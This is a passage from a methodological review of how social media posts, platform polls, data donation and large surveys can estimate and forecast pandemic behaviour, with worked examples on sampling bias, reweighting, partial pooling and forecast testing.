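The study predicted case counts rather than behaviour, but it shows why a large pool of posts was useful. Only 3.3% of the COVID-19 posts, about 3,200 a day, reported that somebody had symptoms or a diagnosis. A 1% sample would have held about 32 a day. These reports improved predictions of the official count up to 14 days ahead, and they explained 12.8% of its day-to-day variation that past case counts did not. Other COVID-19 posts predicted cases much less well. Personal reports of behaviour are also rare, so a large pool would probably help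 there too.

Location was still a problem in a pool this large, since only 3.1% of the posts had a location tag. Following links between accounts also misses those with no connections, and a pool built in 2018 leaves out everyone who joined later. Deletion is a particular concern on Weibo, where Chinese censors remove posts promoting collective action within 24 hours, according to research Elmas cites. Posts organising resistance to a lockdown would therefore probably be missing.

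A much smaller sample could still be useful for tracking change if it follows the same people. When researchers draw a new random sample each week, some of the apparent change comes from having different people in it. If they follow the same people instead, the variance of the measured change is multiplied by 1 − r, where r is the correlation between people's behaviour in one week and the next. If r is 0.75, following the same people measures change as accurately as drawing new samples four times as large. But this works only for people whose behaviour is visible every week, and few users post about masks that regularly.

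### Stored samples and open networks

O'Brien and colleagues used the Decahose, a random 10% sample of all tweets, to test whether wellness influencers opposed COVID-19 vaccines more than other accounts that discussed health. Wellness influencers are people who give health advice online without formal oversight. The team identified them from their 2019 tweets, then examined their vaccine tweets from 2020 to 2022. About 20% of the influencers' 3,045 tweets supported vaccination, compared with 42% of the control group's 7,584.

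A 10% sample is good for national counts but poor for studying individuals. Someone who tweeted once about getting vaccinated has a 90% chance of being missing from it, and someone who tweeted about it ten times still has a 35% chance. The team found 264 influencers, but only 161 had vaccine tweets in the sample. Some of the other 103 may have posted vaccine tweets that the sample missed. Because the API had closed, the researchers could not run Botometer to detect automated accounts, and they had to piece together users' profiles by hand and from data they had collected earlier.

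Stored samples are also of little use in a new outbreak unless somebody keeps paying for new posts. Open networks avoid that problem. In a pilot study, Salathé and Mohanty collected more than 90 million posts from one such network, Mastodon, between September 2023 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o mini to label each post by mood, subject and whether it concerned health, and to distinguish personal experience from discussion of policy in the health posts.

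The total comes to about 210,000 posts a day. If 0.5% of them mentioned a behaviour, a researcher would have about 1,000 relevant posts a day, twenty times as many as in the 1% sample above. But they would come from all over the world, so a country that wrote 5% of them would account for about 50 a day. The series also has gaps where data collection failed.

Salathé and Mohanty argue that tracking a disease does not require a representative sample, only a group whose posts about illness rise and fall with real cases. They also note that Twitter was not much larger than today's open networks when researchers first used it to study influenza. Their argument for using such a group is stronger for illness than for behaviour. Influenza infects people of all political views, so even an unusual group of users will probably fall ill at about the same time as everyone else. But a campaign against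 a vaccine can spread on one platform and not another. According to Salathé and Mohanty, Mastodon's early users included many left-leaning academics and open-source enthusiasts, so a sudden rise in vaccine refusal might never show up there.

### Asking users directly

A poll on a social network needs no API or classifier, and it can cover topics that people rarely post about. Mortaga, Nunner and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Epidemiological Data Collection on Social Media for COVID-19*, tried this in Germany in July 2023. Five academics with between 750 and 65,000 Twitter followers posted polls on how often people had been infected, and one of them also posted the polls on Mastodon. A link at the end led to a longer survey, which 867 people started. The abstract reports 6,127 poll answers, but the tables add up to 6,172. About 190 of these seem to have been clicks by people who only wanted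 to see the results.

The team compared the answers with those of about 5,000 people in MuSPAD, a German cohort study that tests people for antibodies.

| Source | Never infected | Infected once | Infected twice or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter poll | 28% | 55% | 17% |
| Mastodon poll | 38% | 50% | 12% |
| Linked survey | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| MuSPAD | 30% | 58% | 12% |

The polls' differences from MuSPAD were small by a standard measure, Cohen's w. To calculate it, researchers square the gap in each column, divide the square by the MuSPAD share, add up the results and take the square root. A value of 0.1 counts as small and 0.3 as medium, and w was 0.152 on Twitter and 0.188 on Mastodon. But the Mastodon difference included an 8-point gap in the share of users who had never been infected. When behaviour changes by two points a week, a poll with an 8-point error would be less accurate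 than repeating last week's figure.

MuSPAD tests for antibodies, but this comparison uses infections that its participants reported themselves, so the polls agreed with another survey, not with laboratory results. Established surveys can also differ more from each other than the polls did from MuSPAD. In COSMO, a national online survey in late November 2022, 50% of respondents said they had never been infected, a difference of 20 points from MuSPAD. Mortaga and colleagues attribute this to COSMO's earlier date, but MuSPAD's infection counts ran only to the end of 2022, and a few weeks can hardly explain a gap that large.

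The results were worse for vaccination, the only behaviour the comparison covers. Only 10 people in the linked survey reported being unvaccinated, and about a third gave no answer. Both the linked survey and MuSPAD showed higher vaccination rates than the official records. People with strong views about a pandemic are probably more likely to answer questions about it, which distorts measures of vaccination more than measures of infection.

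Recruitment explains much of the problem. About 90% of the votes came through the accounts of two professors, and 86% of the people in the linked survey had higher education, compared with 34% of the population. The team reweighted the survey by age, which barely changed the trend in infections, but could not reweight the polls because Twitter and Mastodon release only the totals for each answer. The platform also made a difference, as the academic who posted on both got 31% "never infected" on Twitter and 38% on Mastodon.

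Polls, like the photographs of masks, would probably track change better than they measure levels, as long as the same accounts asked the same question every week. Mortaga and colleagues propose a tool that would post polls automatically every week or two, but they have tested only one round.

Data donation, in which users hand over their own platform data, can supply personal details that polls lack, especially if donors also answer a survey. The donated data can include private posts, and researchers can use the survey to ask donors what they actually did. They could then find out how often people who wear masks post about it, and in principle use that rate to interpret other users' public posts.

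The main weakness of data donation is that few people take part, and those who do differ from those who don't. For *Combining Survey and Social Media Data* (2022), Hadler, Klösch and colleagues surveyed 2,560 adults in Austria, Germany and German-speaking Switzerland in the summer of 2020 and asked for the names of their social media accounts. Sharing an account name asks less of people than a full data donation, yet only about a third of account holders agreed. The survey also asked for views on mandatory vaccination, contact tracing and masks, which the team combined into a score from 1 (opposed) to 5 (in favour).

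| Group | People | Average support for measures |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 2,541 | 3.09 |
| Has a Twitter account | 403 | 3.27 |
| Gave a Twitter account that researchers could read | 79 | 3.40 |
| Also tweeted about COVID-19 | 20 | 3.63 |

Support rises with every step. A forecast based on the last group would exaggerate support for the measures, even though its tweets mostly matched its survey answers. The steps among Twitter users are uncertain because the groups are small. Hadler and colleagues found a statistically significant link between support and sharing a Facebook account, which 612 people with a score had done. On Twitter, they found a significant link only for the question about contact tracing. They suggest that people like to appear in a good light to scientists, though they did not ask people for their reasons.

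Asking people to donate their posts is also expensive. The survey reached 128 people for each one whose tweets about COVID-19 the team could read, so a group of 1,000 would require a survey of about 128,000. Donors would be most useful if researchers recruited them before an outbreak, when there is time to find them and people have not yet formed opinions about the measures.

### Partial pooling

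Regional estimates from small samples force a choice between two poor options. A region's own posts give a noisy figure, and the national figure ignores everything particular to the region. Partial pooling is a weighted average of the two:

regional estimate = w × local share + (1 − w) × national share

The weight w depends on how much local data there is and how much regions really differ:

w = n / (n + s²/t²)

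Here n is the number of local posts, s² is the variance of a single post, which is p(1 − p) for a share p, and t is the standard deviation of the true shares across regions. The weight approaches 1 as the number of local posts grows. A region with no posts has a weight of 0 and gets the national figure.

Suppose 20% of posts nationally describe staying at home, and true regional shares typically differ from this by 5 percentage points. Then s² is 0.16, t² is 0.0025, and s²/t² is 64. In each of the three regions below, 30% of the local posts describe staying at home.

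| Local posts | Weight on local data | Estimate | Error of local share alone | Error after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.24 | 22.4% | 8.9 points | 4.4 points |
| 100 | 0.61 | 26.1% | 4.0 points | 3.1 points |
| 400 | 0.86 | 28.6% | 2.0 points | 1.9 points |

With 20 posts, most of the apparent difference from the national figure is probably due to chance, so the method discards most of that difference, but with 400 posts it keeps nearly all of it.

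Forecasters can estimate t from the data. If the observed shares vary between regions by 10 points and chance alone would produce 8.7, then t² is 10² − 8.7², or about 24, and t is about 5 points. The German poll team used a related method to compare its recruiters. One recruiter's poll had only 97 valid answers, of which 18% were "never infected". A model of this kind would move that 18% towards the average of all the recruiters, but would hardly move a figure based on 2,054 answers.

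Partial pooling can hide the regions that matter most. If a small region goes into lockdown before the rest of the country, its true share may be 60%, but with 20 posts the formula would estimate it at about 30%. A forecaster who knows about the lockdown can pool the region with others under the same rules, or with its own figures from previous days, instead of with the whole country. Partial pooling also doesn't correct for differences between people who post and people who don't. If those who post are more cautious everywhere, the national figure is too high and pooling spreads the error to every region.

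Pooling would have let Daughton and colleagues keep, at a lower weight, the weeks they left out because a state had fewer than 50 located tweets. Even 50 tweets is a small sample, and the same weight can be used to estimate how much it weakens a correlation. With the figures above, and assuming that a state's true share varies by 5 points from week to week, the weight for 50 tweets is 0.44. The true correlation between tweets and movement is then multiplied by the square root of that weight, 0.66, so a correlation of –0.6 would appear as –0.4. This may explain much of why the correlation is weaker in states with few tweets, such as Arkansas.

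## How do people who post differ from everyone else?

Even a complete collection of posts about an outbreak covers only people who post. To see how unusual these people are, Denis-Robichaud, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Opinions Shared on Social Media About COVID-19 Public Health Measures*, asked Canadians what they had tweeted and what they had done. They ran 27 online surveys between September 2020 and March 2022 and collected 40,230 responses. Panel members could answer again after sitting out four rounds, so fewer than 40,230 people took part.

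Up to August 2021, 20.6% of Canadians had used Twitter in the previous fortnight, and 29.9% of those users had tweeted about COVID-19, so about 6% of the population produced all the tweets a forecaster could have used. Even fewer, roughly 5% (1,916 responses over the whole study), tweeted about health measures, including vaccination. Of those who did, 49.4% described their tweets as critical of the measures, 39.8% as supportive and 10.7% as neutral.

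Most Canadians were following the measures. About 11% reported wearing a mask in public places only sometimes, rarely or never, and 10.8% said they would not get vaccinated. Anyone who took critical tweets as a sign of refusal would have overestimated refusal more than fourfold.

| What respondents had tweeted in the previous fortnight | Would not get vaccinated | Adjusted odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
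| Nothing about COVID-19, or did not use Twitter | 10.5% | 1 (comparison group) |
| About COVID-19, but not about health measures | 10.8% | 1.12 |
| In support of health measures | 2.2% | 0.20 |
| Neutrally about health measures | 18.9% | 1.62 |
| Critically about health measures | 31.7% | 4.10 |

Part of the overestimate comes from treating criticism as refusal, when more than two-thirds of the critics had been vaccinated, planned to be or were unsure. The rest comes from who tweets. Applying the table's refusal rates to the mix of critics, supporters and neutrals who tweeted about the measures gives about 19% refusal, still far above 10.8%.

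Twitter users were younger than other Canadians and more likely to be men, to live in large cities and to have a degree, but they refused vaccination at a similar rate. In the surveys up to November 2021, 19.0% of users who tweeted about COVID-19 refused vaccination, compared with 8.2% of those who tweeted only about other things. Together, about 11% of users refused, close to the 12.2% of people who did not use Twitter. The distortion therefore came from which users chose to tweet about the pandemic.

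The distortion also varied by region. In Quebec, where only 14.3% of people used Twitter, 21.8% of those who tweeted about COVID-19 reported poor mask-wearing, compared with 5.0% of non-users. In the Atlantic provinces, the figures were 4.0% and 6.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. A correction that worked in Quebec would therefore have made the Atlantic estimate worse.

### What a tweet reveals about one person

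An odds ratio compares the odds of something in two groups. Among critics, 31.7% refused vaccination and 68.3% did not, so the odds of refusal were 0.46. In the comparison group, 10.5% refused, so the odds were 0.12. Dividing 0.46 by 0.12 gives about 4. The published odds ratio of 4.10 also adjusts for age, income, the strictness of the rules and the period. Critics were about three times as likely to refuse as the comparison group, not four times, because the ratio compares odds rather than probabilities. Supporters' odds of refusal were a fifth of the comparison group's.

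A person's opinion is therefore quite informative about their behaviour, but much less informative about the population, because the critics who tweeted made up only about 2% of all responses. If a third of them refused vaccination, they accounted for roughly 7% of everyone who refused. The other 93% had tweeted nothing critical, and most had not tweeted about the pandemic at all.

The odds ratios may also be too far from 1. Respondents reported their own behaviour, and Denis-Robichaud and colleagues suggest that supporters may have exaggerated their compliance and critics their defiance. Respondents also classified their own tweets, presumably more accurately than any program could. A classifier that confused some critics with supporters would make the link between opinion and behaviour look weaker.

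### Why collecting more posts does not help

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng published a formula in 2018 that separates the error of an average into three parts. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, a paper with Meng among its authors, give it as

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

N is the size of the population and n is the size of the sample. σ is the standard deviation of the trait in the population, which is √(p(1 − p)) when a share p of people have the trait. ρ, the data defect correlation, is the correlation across the whole population between having the trait and being in the sample. Under random sampling, ρ is zero on average and typically about 1/√N in size for any one sample.

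Suppose 250,000 of 255 million adults answer a survey, 60% of all adults are vaccinated, and ρ is 0.005. The second term is √(254,750,000/250,000), or 31.9, and σ is √(0.6 × 0.4), or 0.49. The error is 0.005 × 31.9 × 0.49 = 0.078, so the survey reports about 68% instead of 60%. The usual margin of error for 250,000 answers is about ±0.2 points, so the wrong figure would look precise.

In this example, a correlation of 0.005 between being vaccinated and answering the survey means that about 11 in every 10,000 vaccinated adults answer, compared with 8 in every 10,000 unvaccinated adults. Nobody running the survey would notice this gap, but the correlation is 80 times what a random sample would typically produce.

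The size of the random sample that would be equally accurate is

effective sample size = n/(N − n) × 1/ρ²

which here is 39. The quarter of a million answers are worth as much as 39 answers from people chosen at random.

The second term of the formula shrinks as n grows, but a larger sample reduces the error only if ρ stays the same. If the team sends four times as many invitations and vaccinated people remain 1.4 times as likely to answer, ρ doubles, the second term halves and the survey estimate is still 68%. Similarly, a larger quota of tweets from the platform brings in more posts from the same kinds of people.

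Suppose a team had identified every Canadian who tweeted about health measures and knew for certain whether each would accept a vaccine. By the same formula, it would estimate refusal at about 19% instead of 10.8%. A random sample of 16 people would typically come as close.

### The Facebook survey of vaccine uptake

Researchers can rarely calculate the data defect correlation because they do not know the true figure. Vaccination is an exception, since the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main American public health agency, published the number of people who had received a first dose. Bradley and colleagues used this count to check three surveys from the first months of 2021.

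The largest of the three surveys was a collaboration between Facebook and two American universities. According to *Using Proxy Pattern-Mixture Models to Explain Bias* (2023), it ran from April 2020 to June 2022 and showed a new sample of users an invitation at the top of their feed every day. The second, the Census Bureau's Household Pulse, recruited people by text message and email. The third, by the news site Axios and the polling company Ipsos, drew on a panel recruited by post from a list of addresses. Ipsos gave internet access and tablets to members who had none at home.

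| Survey | Responses | Share of those invited who took part | Overestimate by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 250,000 a week | 1% | 17 points |
| Household Pulse | 75,000 a round | 6–8% | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 a round | 50% | 4.2 points |

The Axios–Ipsos margin of error included the CDC figure in 10 of 11 rounds. The Facebook survey's effective sample size fell below 10 in April 2021. Errors in the CDC's count probably do not explain the gap, because the count was about 62% of adults in mid-May and even a 10% error would be only about six points.

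The problem was worse in India. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) compared the Indian version of the Facebook survey with the government's vaccination register. The survey had about 25,000 respondents a week and overestimated first doses by 37 percentage points on average. Facebook reached only 40% of Indian adults, and 74% of respondents had been to college, compared with 13% of the population. A telephone survey of 2,700 people a week was wrong by 14 points.

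Small surveys can also be inaccurate. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compares 34 surveys of vaccination among Germans aged 18 to 59 with a benchmark for the same period. Their errors ranged from an underestimate of 10.7 percentage points to an overestimate of 17.8, and the median absolute error was 9.8. Surveys that began after June 2021 were less accurate than earlier ones, and most surveys with a clear error overestimated vaccination.

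Errors like these can carry over into social media research that uses surveys as ground truth. For example, *Using COVID-19 Vaccine Attitudes Found in Tweets to Predict Vaccine Perceptions* reports that positive tweets were related to vaccine acceptance in the Household Pulse survey.

### Post-stratification

The standard remedy is post-stratification, which reweights the sample until its mix of groups matches the population. Each person in a group gets the weight

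weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the sample

Suppose 60% of adults have no degree and 40% have one, but only 30% of the sample has no degree. Half of adults without a degree and 80% of those with one are vaccinated, so the true vaccination rate is 62%.

| | No degree | Degree | Unweighted result | Weighted result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of population | 60% | 40% | | |
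| Share of sample | 30% | 70% | | |
| Weight | 2 | 0.57 | | |
| Vaccinated in sample, if the sample is skewed only by education | 50% | 80% | 71% | 62% |
| Vaccinated in sample, if vaccinated people are also 1.5 times as likely to answer | 60% | 86% | 78% | 70% |

Weighting by education removes the whole error if the sample is skewed only by education. In the last row, vaccinated people are also more likely to answer than unvaccinated people with the same education, perhaps because they trust institutions more. Weighting then removes only about half of the error. The team cannot detect the remaining error, because the weighted sample matches the population on everything the team has measured.

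Perrotta, Grow and colleagues (2021), in *Behaviours and attitudes in response to the COVID-19 pandemic*, surveyed people's behaviour by recruiting respondents through Facebook advertisements. They collected 71,612 questionnaires in eight countries in about five weeks from 13 March 2020, fast enough to follow the first lockdowns. Between 62% and 70% of respondents in each country were women, so the team used post-stratification to weight the responses by sex, age and region. They found that mask-wearing ranged from about 7% in the Netherlands to about 60% in Italy, and rose in most of the countries before masks became compulsory.

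These estimates are plausible, but the team did not check them against an independent record. The weights also left out education, although 71% of the French respondents and 60% of the American ones had been to university. Perrotta and colleagues acknowledge that their weights cannot correct for people choosing whether to answer. In March 2020, people worried about the virus were presumably more likely both to click on an advertisement for a survey about it and to wear a mask.

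Post-stratification has done better with Twitter polls about elections. Scarano, Vasudevan and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Estimating Support for U.S. Presidential Candidates in Twitter Polls*, studied 1,753 polls from the 2016 and 2020 campaigns, with about a million votes in total. In 2020 the median poll gave Donald Trump 60%, compared with 43% in conventional polls. The polls with the most votes were the most biased, with a median of 86% for Trump in the top 15%.

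Votes in Twitter polls are anonymous, so the team studied the users who had retweeted or liked each poll. It estimated their age and sex from their profiles and their politics from the accounts they followed. It then measured how a poll's result depended on the mix of these users, and calculated what the result would have been if that mix had matched the people who voted in the election. The corrected estimates were within 0.9 points of the election result in 2016 and 1.9 points in 2020.

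The method was much less accurate for groups such as women or people under 30, with an average error of 8 to 10 points, so some errors must have cancelled out in the overall estimate. The method's error also rose sharply with fewer than about 100 polls. The team took the mix of voters from exit polls at the same elections, which nobody has before the vote, so the result is not a forecast.

Politics was one of the weighting variables, and it had the strongest link to the poll results. A team measuring masks or vaccination would want to weight by politics too, at least in the United States, but would find it harder. According to Bradley and colleagues, there is no agreed figure for the political make-up of all adults, and the law bars Census agencies from asking about it. Working out users' politics from the accounts they follow also takes data that Twitter stopped giving researchers for free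 in 2023.

Weighting by the usual traits was not enough to make the vaccination surveys accurate. The Facebook survey's weights did not include education, and people with no more than a high school education made up 21% of its weighted sample but 39% of adults. The Household Pulse weighted by education and race but still overestimated vaccine uptake by 14 percentage points. Neither survey weighted by politics or by whether people lived in rural areas.

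How people are recruited seems to matter more than how their answers are weighted. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted one Axios–Ipsos round by age and sex alone, as the Facebook survey did, its error rose by only one point. It overestimated vaccination by 2 points, compared with 11 for the Facebook survey at about the same time. Data donation would probably have the same recruitment problem.

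Researchers can use an official record of one behaviour to correct estimates of another. Since June 2021, a panel run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC has weighted its COVID-19 surveys so that the share of vaccinated respondents matches the CDC's count. Yang and colleagues tried a related method on vaccine hesitancy, which no register records. They estimated from the Axios–Ipsos survey how hesitancy falls as vaccination rises, then used the CDC's count to correct the Facebook figures. The median error fell from 13 points to 1. However, the benchmark for hesitancy also came from the Axios–Ipsos survey, so the test favoured the method.

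### Can a biased sample still track change?

As with the photographs of masks, a constant bias would distort the level but not the change from week to week. Yang and colleagues tested this with the American Facebook survey between February and May 2021. The median error was 12.8 points for the level of vaccination but 0.7 points for the weekly change. The effective sample size was 15 for the level and 10,113 for the weekly change. In India, the median error was 39 points for the level and 0.3 points for the weekly change.

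These results seem to contradict Bradley and colleagues, who found that the Facebook survey exaggerated the speed of the vaccine rollout as well as its level. Both are right, because small weekly errors in the same direction add up. In Yang and colleagues' figures, the survey's estimate rose from 20.7% to 76.9%, while the CDC's count rose from 15.6% to 61.9%. The survey therefore exaggerated the rise by about a fifth, and its overestimate grew from 5 to 15 percentage points, although no single week looked badly wrong.

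The bias can change even if people's willingness to answer stays the same. The following table assumes that vaccinated people are always 1.4 times as likely to answer as unvaccinated people.

| True share vaccinated | Share among respondents | Error | Rise among respondents for each true rise of 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.5% | 3.5 points | |
| 30% | 37.5% | 7.5 points | 24.0 points |
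| 50% | 58.3% | 8.3 points | 20.8 points |
| 70% | 76.6% | 6.6 points | 18.2 points |
| 90% | 92.6% | 2.6 points | 16.1 points |

The survey exaggerates the rise at first and understates it later. The ratio also changed in practice. The figures imply that vaccinated people were about 1.4 times as likely as unvaccinated people to appear in the weighted Facebook sample in February, and about twice as likely in May. The likely reason, according to Bradley and colleagues, is that vaccination depended mostly on eligibility early in the rollout, but by May it depended on who wanted a vaccine, and those people may also be more willing to answer surveys.

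*Big data, big problems* (2021), by the team behind the Facebook survey, argues that no single number can measure a survey's suitability for every purpose. It estimates that, for deciding which areas should get resources, the survey's effective sample size was thousands or tens of thousands of responses a week. In March 2021 the survey's ranking of states by vaccination hardly matched the CDC's (a rank correlation of 0.31, where 1 is a perfect match), but by May the correlation was 0.78. The survey therefore ranked states fairly well once they differed clearly, but poorly in the early weeks, when health officials were still deciding where to send help.

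Posts are probably less reliable than surveys for tracking change, because people decide each week whether to post. In *Comparing covariation among vaccine hesitancy and broader beliefs*, Nowak, Chen and colleagues (2020) compared a 2018 survey of American parents with 2017 tweets about the same beliefs, including conspiracy theories and claims about vaccines. They removed likely bots and inferred users' opinions from the websites they linked to. In both sources, people who believed one conspiracy theory tended to believe others and to doubt that vaccines benefit the public.

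The share of people holding each belief differed greatly between the Twitter accounts and the parents. For example, 56% of the accounts agreed that aircraft trails contain secretly released chemicals and 6% disagreed, whereas more than half of the parents strongly disagreed and fewer than 10% strongly agreed. The accounts had already been resampled to match the parents in the number of topics on which they held strong views. People who think the trails are harmless have little reason to tweet about them.

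Nowak and colleagues suggest that tweets could show how the links between beliefs change, for example after a public health campaign. They compared only one year of tweets with one survey, so they did not test this. Even if they are right, a forecaster would learn which beliefs go together, but not how many people hold them or whether that number is rising.

In Canada, supportive tweets about health measures were more common in late 2020 and critical tweets in early 2022, but surveys showed that the share of Canadians who refused vaccination fell from 15.1% to 9.8% over the same period. A forecaster who took rising criticism as a sign of rising refusal would have got the direction wrong. The comparison is rough because the tweets covered all health measures, not only vaccines, and some people who were tired of restrictions had probably been vaccinated. Supporters may also have lost interest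 in tweeting once most people around them had been vaccinated.

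## How is a social media signal turned into a forecast?

A measure taken from posts becomes a forecast once an equation links it to a later value of the behaviour. The simplest useful equation is

yₜ₊ₕ = a + b × yₜ + c × xₜ + e

Here yₜ is the behaviour now, such as the percentage of people staying at home this week, and yₜ₊ₕ is the same percentage h weeks later. The signal, xₜ, might be the number of posts about staying at home per 100,000 inhabitants. The coefficient b measures how much the current behaviour carries over to h weeks later, c is the change in the forecast when the signal rises by one, a is a constant, and e is the forecast error. A program picks the a, b and c that give the smallest errors on past weeks, so the team needs both posts and ground truth for those weeks.

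Suppose a is 5, b is 0.8 and c is 0.5. If 50% of people stay at home now and the signal is 10, the forecast for two weeks from now is 5 + (0.8 × 50) + (0.5 × 10) = 50%. If the signal is 16 instead, the forecast is 53%.

With a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0, the equation repeats the last value, which is the usual baseline. With only c set to 0, it uses only the behaviour's own history. Posts therefore help only if they contain something that the latest official figure does not, and they are most likely to help when that figure is old. If the last survey took place three weeks ago, posts written since then may show what has changed. Errors in classifying the posts add noise to the signal, which pulls c towards zero.

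### Why correlation is a poor test

Two series that both rise over time will correlate even if they are unrelated. For example, vaccine doses and hours of daylight in the United States both rose from January to April 2021. A shared trend may also explain part of the correlation that Oh and colleagues found between vaccination tweets and doses. One remedy is to correlate weekly changes instead of levels.

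A close fit to past data is also weak evidence that an equation will forecast well. Adding any variable, even a random one, never worsens the fit on the weeks used to choose the coefficients, and usually improves it slightly. The proper test is the error on later weeks. In a rolling-origin test, a team might fit the equation to the first 20 weeks, forecast week 22, then add a week and repeat to the end of the data. At each step the team may use only the figures that had arrived by then, and the baseline has to forecast the same weeks.

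The following figures are invented.

| Week | Miss by last-value baseline | Miss by model with posts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 points | 3 points |
| 2 | 3 points | 4 points |
| 3 | 5 points | 4 points |
| Average | 4.0 points | 3.7 points |

The model's average error is 8% smaller, but three weeks of data are too few to show that it is better. It was more accurate in two of the three weeks, and chance alone would produce a result at least that good half the time. If the size of its average advantage and the week-to-week variation in that advantage stayed the same, the team would need about 48 weeks of data for the advantage to reach twice its standard error. In practice they would need more, because errors in neighbouring weeks tend to be similar.

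Comparing the model with an identical one that doesn't use posts shows whether the posts improve its forecasts. A health department also needs to know whether the model beats the best simple forecast available, which may be a different baseline.

### Emotions in tweets and psychiatric emergencies in Singapore

In *Predicting public mental health needs in a crisis using social media indicators*, Othman, Panchapakesan and colleagues had a daily official record of the behaviour they wanted to predict, which studies of masks or distancing lack. They counted visits to the emergency room of Singapore's Institute of Mental Health, the country's largest psychiatric hospital, on all 549 days from July 2020 to December 2021. There were 31,905 visits, or 58 a day. They also counted 7,901 people whose answers to a questionnaire on Mindline, a government mental health website, put them in the "crisis"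 category.

For the signal, the researchers collected tweets that contained "ncov", "corona" or "covid" and came from users whose profiles placed them in Singapore. They removed spam and any account whose followers outnumbered the accounts it followed, assuming these were news outlets, politicians and other influencers. This rule discarded 62% of the tweets, probably including many from ordinary people, and left 140,598, about 256 a day.

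A program called CrystalFeel sorted each tweet into fear, anger, sadness, joy or no specific emotion, and scored the strength of each emotion from 0 to 1. In an earlier test, its scores for the four emotions correlated with human ratings at 0.70 to 0.74. The joy category was broad enough to include a tweet saluting doctors. The team derived 13 daily measures from the tweets, such as the number of angry tweets and the average intensity of joy. For comparison, the team also used five measures of the epidemic, including new cases and the number of government announcements.

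This equation extends the one above to include more past days. The forecast for a day depends on the outcome on each of the previous L days and, in the fuller version, on the signal on each of those days. The team tried values of L from one to five. To choose signals, the team ran Granger tests, which compare a model that predicts a series from its own past with one that also uses the past of a second series. A significant result does not show causation, despite the usual phrase "Granger-causes", and in this study it does not show whether more joy went with more visits or fewer.

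Ten of the 36 pairs of signal and outcome were significant at the 5% level, and eight of those ten used signals from tweets. Between two and eight pairs would be significant by chance alone, depending on how much the results for different lags overlap. Only the link between the intensity of joy and hospital visits a day later remained significant after a strict correction for the number of tests.

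The team then fitted forecasting models to the first 522 days and tested them on the last 27. The errors below are root mean square errors (RMSE), the square root of the average squared miss, so large misses count more.

| Outcome | Days of history (L) | Signal from tweets | Error without tweets | Error with tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital visits | 1 | Intensity of joy | 6.95 | 7.02 |
| Hospital visits | 2 | Number of tweets | 7.64 | 6.83 |
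| Hospital visits | 4 | Number of angry tweets | 9.83 | 9.91 |
| Mindline crisis | 1 | Number of sad tweets | 4.75 | 5.98 |
| Mindline crisis | 1 | Intensity of joy | 4.75 | 5.86 |
| Mindline crisis | 1 | Number of angry tweets | 4.75 | 4.75 |
| Mindline crisis | 3 | Number of tweets | 5.99 | 5.11 |
| Mindline crisis | 5 | Number of joyful tweets | 5.29 | 4.48 |

Tweets reduced the error in three of the eight comparisons. Intensity of joy, which had the strongest result in the Granger tests, made the forecast of hospital visits slightly worse.

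Othman and colleagues emphasise that the best model for each outcome included tweets. For hospital visits, the error fell from 7.64 to 6.83, or 11%, when they added the number of tweets, with no measure of emotion, to a model with two days of history. But a model with one day of history and no tweets had an error of 6.95, so tweets improved on the best baseline by under 2%, or about a tenth of a visit a day. On a different measure, mean absolute error, the best forecast of hospital visits used no tweets (5.47, compared with 5.74 for the model with the number of tweets).

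The result for Mindline is better. Using the number of joyful tweets reduced the error by 6% compared with the best baseline, on both measures. However, the team tested eight models on the same 27 days, so the lowest error is partly due to luck.

The baselines could also have been stronger. Emergency visits probably vary by day of the week, and a model with at most five days of history cannot use data from the same weekday a week earlier. One baseline with three days of history had an error of 18.49, which suggests something went wrong in fitting it. Adding new COVID-19 cases cut this to 7.25, still higher than the error with one day of history alone.

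This design needs little platform data. Before filtering, the team had about 21,000 tweets a month, roughly twice the limit of X's $100 tier, and the model needs only their daily totals. Finding those tweets requires access to more data, because a search that cannot select users by profile location must first collect matching tweets worldwide.

If the feed stops, the team can go back to a model without tweets if it has already fitted one. In Singapore, this would have made almost no difference to the accuracy of forecasts of hospital visits. A partial cut is more dangerous because the model keeps running. In the invented example above, if a platform supplied only half the posts, the signal would drop from 10 to 5 and the forecast from 50% to 47.5%, although nobody had changed their behaviour.

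### Simulated people who decide whether to wear a mask

In *A computational cognitive model of behaviors and decisions that modulate pandemic transmission*, Pirolli, Lebiere and Orr (2023) start from a theory of memory, whereas a time series model contains no theory of why people change their behaviour. They simulate people with ACT-R, a computer model of human memory and decision-making that psychologists have developed since the 1970s. Each simulated person, or agent, can also represent a group of similar people.

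An agent stores its experiences, and the messages it receives, as separate memories. A memory might record that someone wore a mask in a shop and how good or bad the outcome was. The strength of a memory is

B = ln(Σ tⱼ^(−d))

where tⱼ is the time since the agent's jth encounter with it and d is the rate of forgetting. Repetition makes a memory stronger and time makes it weaker. To judge whether a mask is worth wearing, the agent averages the values in its memories and gives more weight to the stronger ones.

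Suppose d is 0.5 and the weights are proportional to e^B. A message in favour of masks that the agent received yesterday has a weight of 1, and a message against them from four days ago has a weight of 0.5, so the favourable message counts for two-thirds of the average. The agent then compares its options. If wearing a mask has a value of i and not wearing one has a value of j, the probability that it wears one is

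e^i / (e^i + e^j)

With values of 1 and 0.5, this is 62%.

The agents also have self-efficacy, a belief in their own ability to do something, which grows each time they succeed. An agent that has worn a mask through one wave finds it easier to wear one in the next. In simulations of two invented waves, agents wore masks more in the second wave than in the first at the same rate of transmission. Real mask-wearing followed the same pattern, averaging 58%, 72% and 76% across American states in the first three waves of COVID-19. This match only weakly supports the theory, because masks also became easier to buy.

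Another simulation suggests why early posts might matter. Pirolli and colleagues gave one group of agents a higher proportion of messages about the danger of going without a mask than another group (25% versus 15%). The first group kept wearing masks after the messages became less frequent, but the second returned to its old habits because it had often gone without masks and come to no harm.

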